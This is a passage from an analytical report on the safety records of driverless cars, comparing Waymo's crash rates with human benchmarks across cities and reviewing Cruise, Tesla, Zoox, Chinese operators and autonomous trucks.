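Near misses are even more common. Engineers can count hard braking, or moments when the time to collision (the distance to another road user divided by the closing speed) falls below a second or two. A fleet can record thousands of these before it has a serious crash. But the counts are useful only if they predict crashes, and a link between near misses and crashes found in human drivers may not hold for software that reacts faster and leaves different gaps. A company could also improve its count without making its cars safer. For example, Uber's test car in Tempe, which suppressed its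 emergency braking and killed Elaine Herzberg, would have looked safer by a count of hard stops than a car that braked for her.

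## Waymo's crash record compared with human drivers

Waymo's driverless cars are in fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. Independent researchers and the company agree on this, but not on the size of the difference. IIHS found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police, while Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes that injure anyone. Both figures depend on a benchmark for human drivers' crash rate on comparable roads, and building one requires several debatable choices.

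### How IIHS counted the crashes

Until June 2025, the federal crash-reporting order covered even trivial contacts. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the companies' written accounts of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. Without that condition, a light bump that broke a costly sensor could have counted as a serious crash.

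The three researchers started with 1,692 reports. Removing duplicates and updates left 977 incidents. They then dropped 241 that happened off public roads or under manual driving, were not crashes, or had no usable description. At least two of the researchers had to agree on how to code each of the remaining 736, and they settled disagreements by discussion. They always counted a crash as police-reportable if an airbag deployed, but usually did not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. They marked doubtful cases "maybe" and counted them as reportable, which makes the companies' records look worse.

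The human crash rate was calculated by dividing police-reported crashes in the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin areas by federal estimates of the miles driven there. It excludes freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use them. Human drivers had 4.06 crash involvements per million miles, over about 222 billion miles. Waymo had 64 in 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. Waymo's rate was 0.32 times the human rate (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40), so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

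The researchers' judgement about what to count matters far more than chance, as a calculation from their data shows.

| Waymo driverless crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers (4.06) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every crash in the IIHS sample | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |
| Police-reportable, including "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Police-reportable, clear cases only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

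Waymo's true crash rate would match the human rate only if 139 of the 308 crashes the researchers rejected were in fact reportable, which seems unlikely. Across all companies, the federal data record police involvement in 16% of the crashes they rejected, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of those they judged clearly reportable, so their coding matches actual police involvement fairly well.

As an outside check, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to apply written reportability rules to the same kind of accounts. The model classed 26.8% of crashes as possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% for the IIHS researchers. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, from 64 to 79, its rate would still be 61% below the human rate.

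### Results by city

The overall figure hides large differences between cities.

| City | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference, all crashes | Difference, injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 81% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 77% lower |
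| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher | no Waymo injury crashes |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower | 81% lower |

Waymo had two crashes in Austin, where human drivers would have averaged 1.9 over the same distance, but we can learn almost nothing from so few crashes. In San Francisco, it had 25 crashes, compared with the 38 predicted from the human rate. Given the uncertainty in a count of 25, the reduction could be anywhere from about 4% to 58%. However, Waymo's injury crashes in the city were 76% less frequent than those of human drivers, much the same as elsewhere.

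The comparison in Phoenix may slightly favor Waymo. Arizona's threshold for a police-reported crash is $300 of damage, against $1,000 in California and Texas, so its human rate includes more minor crashes. The federal mileage estimate for Phoenix also fell by 18% in 2024 while the number of crashes hardly changed, which raised the human rate from 4.56 to 5.55. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in state reporting. Waymo's 2024 rate in Phoenix was 0.96, well below both human rates.

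The four-city human average also gives Los Angeles a large weight because people drive so much there, whereas Waymo drove mostly in Phoenix. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's miles changes the overall reduction only from 68% to 67%.

### How Waymo builds its benchmark

Waymo also starts from police-reported crashes and leaves out freeways, but it makes two further adjustments. It gives more weight to human crash rates in the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and it raises the human injury rate to allow for crashes that nobody reported. In simplified form, the benchmark is

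B = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …)/(1 − u),

where r is the human crash rate in each small area, w is the share of Waymo's miles driven there, and u is the share of human crashes missing from police records. For injury crashes Waymo takes u to be 0.32, from a national estimate.

Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 1 elsewhere, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 1.6. If Waymo's cars do three-fifths of their driving downtown, human drivers with the same mix of streets would average 2.8, and dividing by 0.68 to account for unreported crashes raises that to 4.1. Both adjustments are reasonable, and together they raise the human rate in this example to more than two and a half times the original average.

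Compared with benchmarks of this kind, Waymo's cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death over 271.3 million miles to June 2026, 82% fewer with an airbag deployment and 82% fewer with any injury. They were in about 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 expected from the benchmark. The table shows the main types of injury crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
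|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles moving side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary (following an earlier crash) | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Intersections account for nearly half of the total reduction. Kusano, Scanlon and their colleagues found the same pattern earlier, over 56.7 million miles, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers, with a confidence interval from 87% to 99%, and its crash rate was not significantly higher in any of the 11 crash types. It improved least on human drivers in rear-end and secondary crashes, which often depend on another driver's mistake.

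Jang's study supports part of this without using mileage. It compares the mix of crash types among driverless cars from all companies, mostly Waymo's, with the mix in a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of crashes that involved a turn across another vehicle's path was between a quarter and a half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. The share that involved only one vehicle was between a fifth and just over a half as large. These results are what we would expect if Waymo's figures are right, because a type of crash that falls by more than the total becomes a smaller share of it.

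The company's results have also been steady. The earliest of these studies, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles against 2.80 for human drivers, a reduction of 85%, over 7.1 million miles to October 2023. Over 170.7 million miles to December 2025, Waymo reported 92% fewer serious crashes, 83% fewer airbag deployments and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Its figures to March 2026 were 94%, 82% and 82%. But each update includes all the miles in the one before, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate sets of miles would be.

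Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, but this figure is stronger evidence in some cities than in others. Human drivers would have had about ten such crashes over Waymo's distance in Los Angeles, so having none there is meaningful evidence of a reduction. In Atlanta they would have had fewer than two, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none.

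The Swiss Re study, which found about 90% fewer insurance claims, measures something different, because a liability claim depends on who was responsible. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) presents the result as evidence that the company was not responsible for the vast majority of its cars' collisions. Using claims data also avoids having to decide which minor contacts to count, although people may be more willing to claim against a large company than against another driver.

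### Where the studies disagree

San Francisco had the smallest reduction of the three main cities in the IIHS study, but Waymo's own figures for injury crashes show a larger reduction there than in any other city. Nearly all of this discrepancy comes from differences in the benchmarks used for human drivers.

| City | Waymo injury crashes per million miles (Waymo) | Human benchmark (Waymo) | Human rate (IIHS) | Reduction by Waymo's benchmark | Reduction by the IIHS human rate |
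|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 71% | 58% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.27 | 90% | 47% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.73 | 65% | 50% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.42 | 84% | 63% |

Dividing the IIHS human rates by 0.68, to allow for unreported crashes as Waymo does, gives 1.96 for Phoenix and 2.54 for Los Angeles, almost exactly Waymo's benchmarks. For Austin and San Francisco it gives 2.09 and 1.87, which are below Waymo's benchmarks. Something else must have raised the benchmarks in those two cities, by a factor of 3.6 in San Francisco.

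The difference probably arises because the IIHS human rate covers the whole San Francisco urbanised area, including Oakland and other places across the bay, while Waymo's driverless cars stayed roughly within the city itself during the study. Denser districts generally have more crashes per mile. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but consider the wider region a reasonable comparison. Waymo's method is better for this purpose because it compares the cars with people driving in the same districts. The IIHS figure of 35% probably understates the benefit. Waymo's figure of a 90% reduction depends heavily on the adjustment being right, but if the true benchmark were half as high, the reduction would still be 80%.

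The comparison in the last column of the table is deliberately unfavorable to Waymo. It sets every injury Waymo reported, however minor, against a human rate that does not account for unreported crashes or the extra danger of dense streets. The periods also differ, because the IIHS data stop in 2024. Even so, Waymo's injury rate across the four cities combined is about half the human rate.

The two studies also seem to conflict over cyclists. Waymo reports 86% fewer crashes that injure a cyclist. The IIHS study has only three police-reportable cyclist crashes, too few to show whether Waymo's cars are safer or more dangerous for cyclists. About two and a half would be expected at the human rate, and the confidence interval runs from 62% fewer crashes to nearly four times as many.

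Waymo's larger sample is more informative, but the result again depends on the benchmark. Waymo's benchmark implies that human drivers have 0.24 cyclist injury crashes per million miles, nearly five times the IIHS rate of 0.05 for cyclist crashes of all kinds. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have about 14 crashes over 271 million miles, and Waymo's nine would not be clearly fewer. Allowing for unreported crashes raises the 14 to 20, and nine is clearly fewer than that. The evidence that there is a reduction is therefore stronger than the evidence for Waymo's figure of 86%, although the true reduction may well be close to that, because Waymo drives in districts that probably have more cyclists than the average suburb.

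### Unreported crashes

Waymo's correction for unreported human crashes accounts for a modest part of the reduction in injury crashes it reports relative to human drivers. Without the correction, the human benchmark falls from 3.77 to 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and the reduction shrinks from 82% to 74%.

The correction is itself uncertain because it uses a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between places. It also assumes that the injuries people fail to report resemble the minor ones that Waymo has to report. The IIHS method avoids this assumption by removing minor crashes from Waymo's count instead. This is partly why IIHS counts 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo, while Waymo counts 0.67.

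Waymo's comparison of airbag deployments is a useful check because it makes no correction for unreported crashes and still finds 82% fewer than for human drivers. Some human drivers probably don't report these crashes either, which would make the true reduction slightly larger. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* similarly argues in the company's defence that people report minor crashes more reliably, to both insurers and the police, when one of the cars is a Waymo.

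### Empty cars

Some of Waymo's advantage in injury crashes comes from having nobody on board, since a human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be injured. Of Waymo's 64 police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car. Six of those 31 (19%) involved an injury or had an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with people in the car (45%).

Jang estimated how much of the difference in severity between driverless and human crashes arises because some driverless cars are empty. Of 167 driverless crashes from several companies, 28% involved an injury, against 66% of comparable human crashes. Among the 80 crashes in which the driverless car had occupants, 44% involved an injury. On this measure, empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. The estimate is rough, because cars carrying passengers may use different roads at different times from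 cars returning to a depot.

The effect on the crash rate is smaller because most of Waymo's advantage comes from having fewer crashes. If the 31 empty cars had led to injuries as often as the occupied ones, the reduction in injury crashes in the IIHS study would fall from 81% to about 74%. The same adjustment would lower Waymo's own figure from 82% to about 75%. Airbags in Waymo's cars deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and they deployed 95% less often than those in human-driven cars.

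Empty miles put fewer people at risk, which is a benefit if they replace miles that somebody would otherwise have driven, but extra empty miles add crashes. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are empty. At that share, its 0.67 injury crashes per million miles becomes roughly 1.3 per million miles with a passenger. That is still about 65% below the benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers, who seldom need to make extra empty trips of this kind in private cars.

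At 18% of the human crash rate, Waymo's cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before the service led to more crashes. Waymo understates its case when it argues that overall driving would have to grow by more than 80% for this to happen.

### Streets, speeds and hours

Judging by the speed limits in the IIHS crash data, Waymo probably does a larger share of its driving on slow streets than people do. Crashes there are less severe, but busy city streets also give a car more chances to crash. This difference could raise or lower Waymo's total number of crashes relative to human drivers, but it probably favours Waymo on serious injuries.

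Waymo's weighting by area removes some of this bias, but it compares districts rather than individual streets. If Waymo's cars choose quiet side streets while most human traffic in the same district uses a fast main road, the human benchmark will be too high for the streets the cars used, an effect neither study measures.

Time of day probably biases the comparison the other way, against Waymo. Waymo acknowledges that human crash rates are generally higher late at night, but its benchmark doesn't adjust for the hour because the mileage data are annual averages. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If this means that Waymo does more of its driving at night than humans do, a benchmark based on all hours is too low and understates Waymo's advantage. It could also mean that Waymo's cars do relatively worse in the dark. Distinguishing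 between these explanations would require mileage by hour for both Waymo and human drivers.

Weather had little influence on the comparison. About 3% of Waymo's crashes and 5% of human drivers' crashes happened on wet roads. The age of the cars probably mattered little too, since Waymo kept nearly all of its advantage when Swiss Re compared Waymo's cars with recent human-driven models.

### Evidence that depends on the company

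Waymo employees wrote most of the studies of Waymo's crash rate. The company has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals and posts the mileage and crash lists so others can repeat the calculations. In a comment that Waymo published, Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute said the consistency across cities helps support Waymo's conclusions.

Even the IIHS study relies on Waymo for its mileage, which no federal rule requires companies to publish, and for the crash accounts that the researchers read. If there were no real reduction in crashes, Waymo would have had to overstate its miles threefold to produce the 68% figure. Hiding injury crashes would be risky, because the federal order requires companies to report them and NHTSA can investigate missing reports.

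The wording of the accounts is a more realistic concern. Jang found that his language model's output tended to reflect the companies' version of events. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other party, but the model's reading of the accounts matched this in only seven. A human reader might make this error less often. Such errors would affect the 68% figure less than a judgement about blame, because the figure counts crashes regardless of who struck whom. However, a mild description could still make a crash seem too minor to report.

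Missy Cummings wanted Waymo to release its Santa Monica video. The IIHS researchers also lacked information, because the companies had redacted at least part of nearly every account the researchers read, and some accounts entirely. Their method is also too slow to keep up with growing fleets, since three people have to read every account. IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the present data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

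### Whether the average driver is a fair standard

The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired, aggressive or looking at a phone. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) calls that standard "way too low" in its headline. Philip Koopman similarly argued for a careful driver as the standard when discussing Santa Monica. A car could beat the average by never being drunk and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person in situations that call for judgement.

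Waymo replies that its comparison measures how the cars change road safety as it is now, and that researchers judge other safety technology the same way. A benchmark for sober, attentive drivers would require data on how many miles they drive, which nobody records. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate. They also warn that having a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a driverless service "safe".

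The earlier IIHS estimate was that better sensing and constant sobriety would prevent about a third of crashes. Cutting the human crash rate by a third lowers it from 4.06 to about 2.7 per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 1.28 is still 53% below that. This comparison is rough, because the IIHS estimate came from a national sample of crashes, which were more serious than most of the ones here. But it suggests that impairment and inattention explain only part of Waymo's advantage.

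Waymo's advantage disappears only if every choice in the comparison is made against it. In the harsh test, its injury rate is 47% of the human rate. Adjusting for empty cars raises this to about 65%, and removing a third of the human crashes brings the two rates roughly level. This combination is unrealistic, because people do leave injury crashes unreported and San Francisco's streets are more dangerous than those of its suburbs. Still, it shows that a claim such as "82% safer than a good driver" would go well beyond the evidence.

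Others would compare Waymo with professional drivers. Waymo says no public data give both crashes and miles for taxi or ride-hail drivers across a wide range of outcomes. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* attempted this comparison using Uber and other ride-hail data from San Francisco, but Waymo had then reported only about a million miles of driverless pilot service there.

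In July 2026, the New York press covered a report claiming that Waymos are more dangerous than the city's professional ride-hail drivers. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, objects that one crash makes up a third of the report's statistical case. In that crash, which was fatal and happened in San Francisco in January 2025, a Tesla travelling at 98 mph ran into a line of cars waiting at a red light, and one of those cars then bumped an empty Waymo. If one crash is a third of the case, the case rests on about three crashes. The 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, which is too wide to show which group is safer.

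## What is known about the other operators

Nearly all the favourable evidence about driverless cars comes from Waymo. The limited evidence about other companies suggests that the technology does not guarantee a good safety record. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco at the same time as Waymo and with similar sensors, but its cars appear to have crashed several times as often. Tesla has begun to publish driverless mileage, and its early figures are promising but incomplete. Outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for most of the other companies.

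### Crashes without miles

In early 2026 David Zipper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver, as Fortune (2026) reported. Teoh and colleagues answered much of that question for Waymo in July. They could not do so for other operators, because companies have to report their crashes to NHTSA but not their miles. Crash rates can't be calculated without mileage, and 20 police-reportable crashes would be an excellent record over 50 million miles but a bad one over 2 million.

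Jang partly got around this by comparing how often a car hits the vehicle ahead with how often another vehicle hits it from behind. Among human drivers the two numbers are equal. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times they were hit from behind. Excluding Waymo's cars, the ratio was one to seven, although the sample was small and the confidence interval ran from zero to almost one to two. Nearly all of the remaining cars were Cruise's. Any system that monitors the road constantly probably shares this advantage, but the ratio doesn't measure how often the cars crash overall.

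In the federal data, Waymo enters "none" as the type of driver in a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that 455 of the 456 crashes listed under "none" from 2021 to 2024 were Waymo's. A study that selects only these crashes can therefore seem to cover driverless cars in general when its data come almost entirely from Waymo.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing against the signal at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car. The human driver fled. The Cruise car braked hard, but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

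Cruise had programmed its cars to move out of traffic after some collisions, to avoid blocking the road, and to stay in place after others. The software wrongly classified this collision as an impact to the side of the car, so the car pulled over. The software had also lost track of the woman, although one of the car's cameras still showed her legs. Engineers Cruise hired to examine the crash concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

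Cruise staff met regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the video they showed ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had played the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise found that employees had tried to play it in several meetings, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but had not mentioned the dragging because they expected the video to show it. Cruise's written crash reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over those reports. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and paid another $500,000.

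California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and the company stopped driverless operation everywhere two days later. It recalled the software in 950 cars, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. Teoh and colleagues cite Cruise's crash and Uber's crash in Tempe as two that were enough to shut down a driverless programme.

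In its recall notice, Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver. At those rates, the chance of at least one such crash in that distance was between 5% and 39%, so Cruise was unlucky or its estimate was too low. At the estimated rates, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would have one such crash every 2.5 to 25 weeks.

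The misclassification was a software fault that Cruise could correct. Its silence about the dragging did more lasting damage, because regulators, and researchers who use the federal reports, rely on companies to describe what happened.

### Cruise's other crashes

The dragging crash alone cannot show whether Cruise's cars were generally less safe than Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues judged 41 of Cruise's driverless crashes to be police-reportable, using the same rules as for Waymo's 64. All but three of the 41 happened in 2023.

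| Police-reportable driverless crashes, 2021 to 2024 | Cruise (41) | Waymo (64) |
|---|---|---|
| In San Francisco | 78% | 39% |
| On roads with limits of 25 mph or less | 88% | 48% |
| Side impact (one car's front into another's side) | 29% | 17% |
| Side impact or other angled collision | 41% | 36% |
| Rear-end | 17% | 30% |
| Reversing | 12% | 2% |
| Automated car was, or may have been, the main contributor | 22% | 16% |

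Side impacts were a larger share of Cruise's crashes, but this is weak evidence that its software was worse at judging cross traffic. The numbers are 12 crashes and 11, and a gap that wide would arise by chance about one time in seven if the two companies' true shares were the same. The gap also narrows sharply when angled collisions are added, as the researchers did when they compared Waymo with human drivers. Some difference is to be expected because Cruise drove mostly in San Francisco, which has many intersections. A share can also be high because other kinds of crash are rare.

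Cruise did not publish mileage by city, but in the autumn of 2023 it announced that it had passed 5 million driverless miles. If that figure is about right, its total of 41 crashes comes to roughly 8 per million miles, compared with 1.56 for Waymo in San Francisco. Even if Cruise had driven 7 million miles, its rate would be nearly four times Waymo's.

It is less clear whether Cruise did worse than human drivers. The human rate for the whole San Francisco urban area was 2.40, but crashes are more frequent in the dense districts where Cruise drove. Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes in the city is 3.6 times what would be expected from the regional rate, and multiplying 2.40 by the same factor gives 8.6. Cruise may therefore have been about as safe as nearby human drivers but much less safe than Waymo.

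### Tesla with a driver watching

Tesla has two safety records that people often confuse. One comes from private owners using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), who must watch the road. The other comes from its taxis operating without a driver.

Tesla owners in North America drive about 5 million miles with supervised self-driving for each major collision, according to Tesla figures that O'Kane (2025) reported in *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*. These figures leave out the crashes that the human drivers prevented.

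Supervising drivers could be preventing many collisions. Fortune (2025) reported that volunteers who log their own drives were recording a critical takeover about every 340 miles in the summer of 2025. At that rate, drivers would take over nearly 15,000 times in 5 million miles. If only one takeover in a thousand prevented a major collision, the same software without a driver would have had about 16 major collisions over that distance instead of one. Nobody knows the true proportion, and the volunteers decide for themselves what counts as critical. The calculation shows only that software with a very good supervised record could still have a poor record without a driver.

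A supervising driver can also cause a crash. In June 2026 a Tesla left a street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and killed a 76-year-old woman in her home. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. The NTSB found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to the Associated Press's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

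Tesla compares miles driven with its supervised software to miles that people drive manually in Teslas, and calls this the most direct and statistically valid comparison. This holds the make of car constant, but owners choose when to use the software. If they switch it off in heavy rain or at a confusing junction, the hardest miles count as manual driving. Tesla separates highway driving from other driving, but that does not distinguish a quiet suburb from a city centre.

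Tesla also publishes a comparison with the US average, which it estimates by dividing the miles driven by all American vehicles by the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. For its own cars, Tesla defines a major collision as one that sets off an airbag or a similar restraint. Cars often need towing when no airbag has gone off, so the different definitions probably make Tesla look safer by comparison. Unreported human crashes have the opposite effect. The federal sources have no comparable split between highway and other roads, so Tesla applied the proportions from its own manually driven cars. It did the same to estimate minor collisions, so the US average for those is based partly on Tesla's own data.

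### Tesla's driverless taxis

When Tesla began its Austin taxi service in June 2025, every car carried an employee the company calls a safety monitor. The first 250,000 miles therefore provide little evidence about driverless safety, and Electrek noted that Tesla had given no data on how often the monitors prevented crashes. By February 2026 the service had reported 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026). EVXL compared this with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers. That comparison is unfair to Tesla because its count includes contacts that nobody would report to the police.

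At the time, outsiders could not tell Tesla's serious crashes from its trivial ones. Tesla had redacted every account in full as confidential business information, which NHTSA's rules allowed (Fortune, 2026). Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and the delivery company Nuro all described their crashes. Tesla also updated its report of a July 2025 crash five months later to add that someone had been hurt and gone to hospital. Some of Tesla's more recent accounts are readable. For example, Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, described a July filing about a crash that happened under a remote operator's control.

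Tesla started removing the monitors on 22 January 2026, but drove few miles without them at first. In July, the company gave a total of 380,000 miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). The total reached 1 million by early September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*) and nearly 2 million by the end of that month.

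The crash counts come from *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), an analysis of the federal filings by a newsletter critical of Tesla. It reports 43 taxi crashes between July 2025 and September 2026, 24 of them in driverless operation. The driverless crashes numbered three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. Tesla must therefore have excluded several reported crashes from its "notable" incidents in July. Mileage grew faster than crashes in the later months, although Motorhead describes them as a surge. The nine driverless crashes up to July occurred over not much more than 380,000 miles, and the next 15 over about 1.5 million.

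Tesla's driverless cars had 24 crashes in nearly 2 million miles over the whole period, or about 12 per million miles. Waymo's rate for crashes of every severity in the IIHS sample was 7.45, even under the broader reporting rules in force until June 2025. This suggests that Tesla's driverless cars crash more often per mile than Waymo's did. The comparison is rough because IIHS left out car parks and Tesla has reported events as slight as hitting a pothole.

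Five of the 43 crashes happened while a remote employee was driving the car, three of them after January. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue on its own. Motorhead found no such crash in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) adds that every remote takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision. This is inevitable, because companies do not file crash reports about takeovers that end well. Judging how risky the practice is would also require the number of successful takeovers.

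The Cybercab, Tesla's car without a steering wheel, had eight reported crashes within about two months of entering service. Only four involved driverless cars, and the others involved test versions with a steering wheel and a human supervisor, in Austin, Tampa, Philadelphia and Lehi, Utah. Most of the eight were minor, though Loynds reports that one in Austin, at 5 mph, sent an injured person to hospital.

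In October 2026 Tesla began publishing a weekly safety report that includes driverless mileage. DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a machine-written summary of the first edition, reports 4.99 million km (3.1 million miles) up to 18 October, with no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. Tesla estimated that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes over the same distance. If its figures are right, cars with the same injury crash rate as human drivers would almost never travel that far without one.

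There are reasons for caution about Tesla's safety record. In September a driverless Model Y in Dallas hit a pothole at about 29 mph, and one of its two passengers reported seeking medical care. The filing in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* classes this as a minor injury with hospitalisation. Tesla may not regard it as a crash injury, but the total is so small that whether it is counted matters. At the IIHS human rate for Austin, which covers only injuries in police reports, human drivers would have had 4.4 injury crashes over 3.1 million miles, and the chance of one or none would be 7%. Tesla's taxis also stayed off the road between midnight and 6 a.m. during this period, when human crash rates are generally higher. Human drivers would have been in only 0.07 fatal crashes over that distance, so the record provides no evidence about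 deaths.

On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether the total includes supervised driving. If the total excludes it, the fleet must have averaged more than a million driverless miles a week since mid-October. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, reports that the fleet's best week until then was 558,000 miles.

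Austin may soon allow a direct comparison of Tesla and Waymo. Tesla drove 438,000 driverless miles there in one October week, and Waymo averaged 406,000 a week in the spring. At that pace, each company would cover more than 20 million miles there in a year. If Waymo crashed at its IIHS rate and Tesla at twice that rate, they would have about 27 and 58 police-reportable crashes, a clear difference. Someone would still have to judge both companies' crash accounts by the same rules, and Tesla would have to keep its own readable.

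### Zoox, the Chinese companies and trucks

Zoox filed 53 of the crashes in the IIHS sample, and the researchers judged ten of them police-reportable. Almost none involved driverless operation, because the sample ends in 2024 and Zoox opened its driverless service to the public in September 2025. Its later filings describe individual crashes, but without regular mileage figures for each city, researchers cannot use them to calculate a crash rate to compare with Waymo's.

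The Chinese companies are harder to assess, although Baidu's fleet is probably the only other one with experience on Waymo's scale. Baidu announced in late 2025 that Apollo Go had driven 140 million km (87 million miles) with nobody at the wheel. Calculating a crash rate would also require a full list of crashes over that distance, and the American crash-reporting order does not apply to cars in Wuhan or Beijing. The public learns mostly of single incidents that make the news, which cannot show how many others went unreported. An Apollo Go car hit a pedestrian in Wuhan in July 2024, apparently causing only slight injuries, and another fell into a construction pit in Chongqing in August 2025 with a passenger on board, who was unhurt.

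A human benchmark for Chinese cities would also be difficult to build. WHO estimated that about 256,000 people died on China's roads in 2016, more than four times the number the police recorded. If police miss crashes on that scale, a company could have fewer crashes than human drivers and still look worse against official figures.

Pony.ai and WeRide have shares listed in the United States, so they publish accounts for investors, but fleet sizes and revenue don't show how often their cars crash. One of Pony.ai's crashes is well documented because it happened in California. In October 2021 a driverless Pony.ai car in Fremont hit a road divider and a sign after its automated driving system shut down during a turn. No other vehicle was involved, so the crash cannot be blamed on another driver. The state suspended the company's driverless permit, and Pony.ai recalled the software in three cars.

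Driverless trucks have the shortest record. Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in 2025, and by early 2026 it reported about 250,000 driverless miles with no collision that it attributed to its system. This excludes any crashes that Aurora blames on others, which a crash involvement rate would count. The distance is also too short to measure fatal crash risk. Large trucks in the United States are in slightly fewer than two fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so human truck drivers would have had about a one in 200 chance of a fatal crash over 250,000 miles.

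Waymo's results cannot substitute for data on Aurora's trucks, because Waymo's published comparison covers cars on city streets and excludes freeways, where the trucks do most of their driving. A loaded truck can also weigh 20 times as much as a car and needs much more room to stop, so its software has to recognise hazards from farther away.

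## Faults that appeared after deployment

Waymo's cars have a low crash rate on city streets, yet the company has had to correct several serious faults since it began carrying the public. Its cars drove past school buses while children were getting on or off, entered closed freeway lanes, and blocked junctions when the traffic lights lost power. Few of the known incidents ended in a collision, so they hardly affect the crash statistics.

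### One fault in every car

Cars in a driverless fleet run the same software, so if one misreads a road closure, the next to arrive will probably misread it too, whereas a second human driver might read it correctly. On a single day in May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area.

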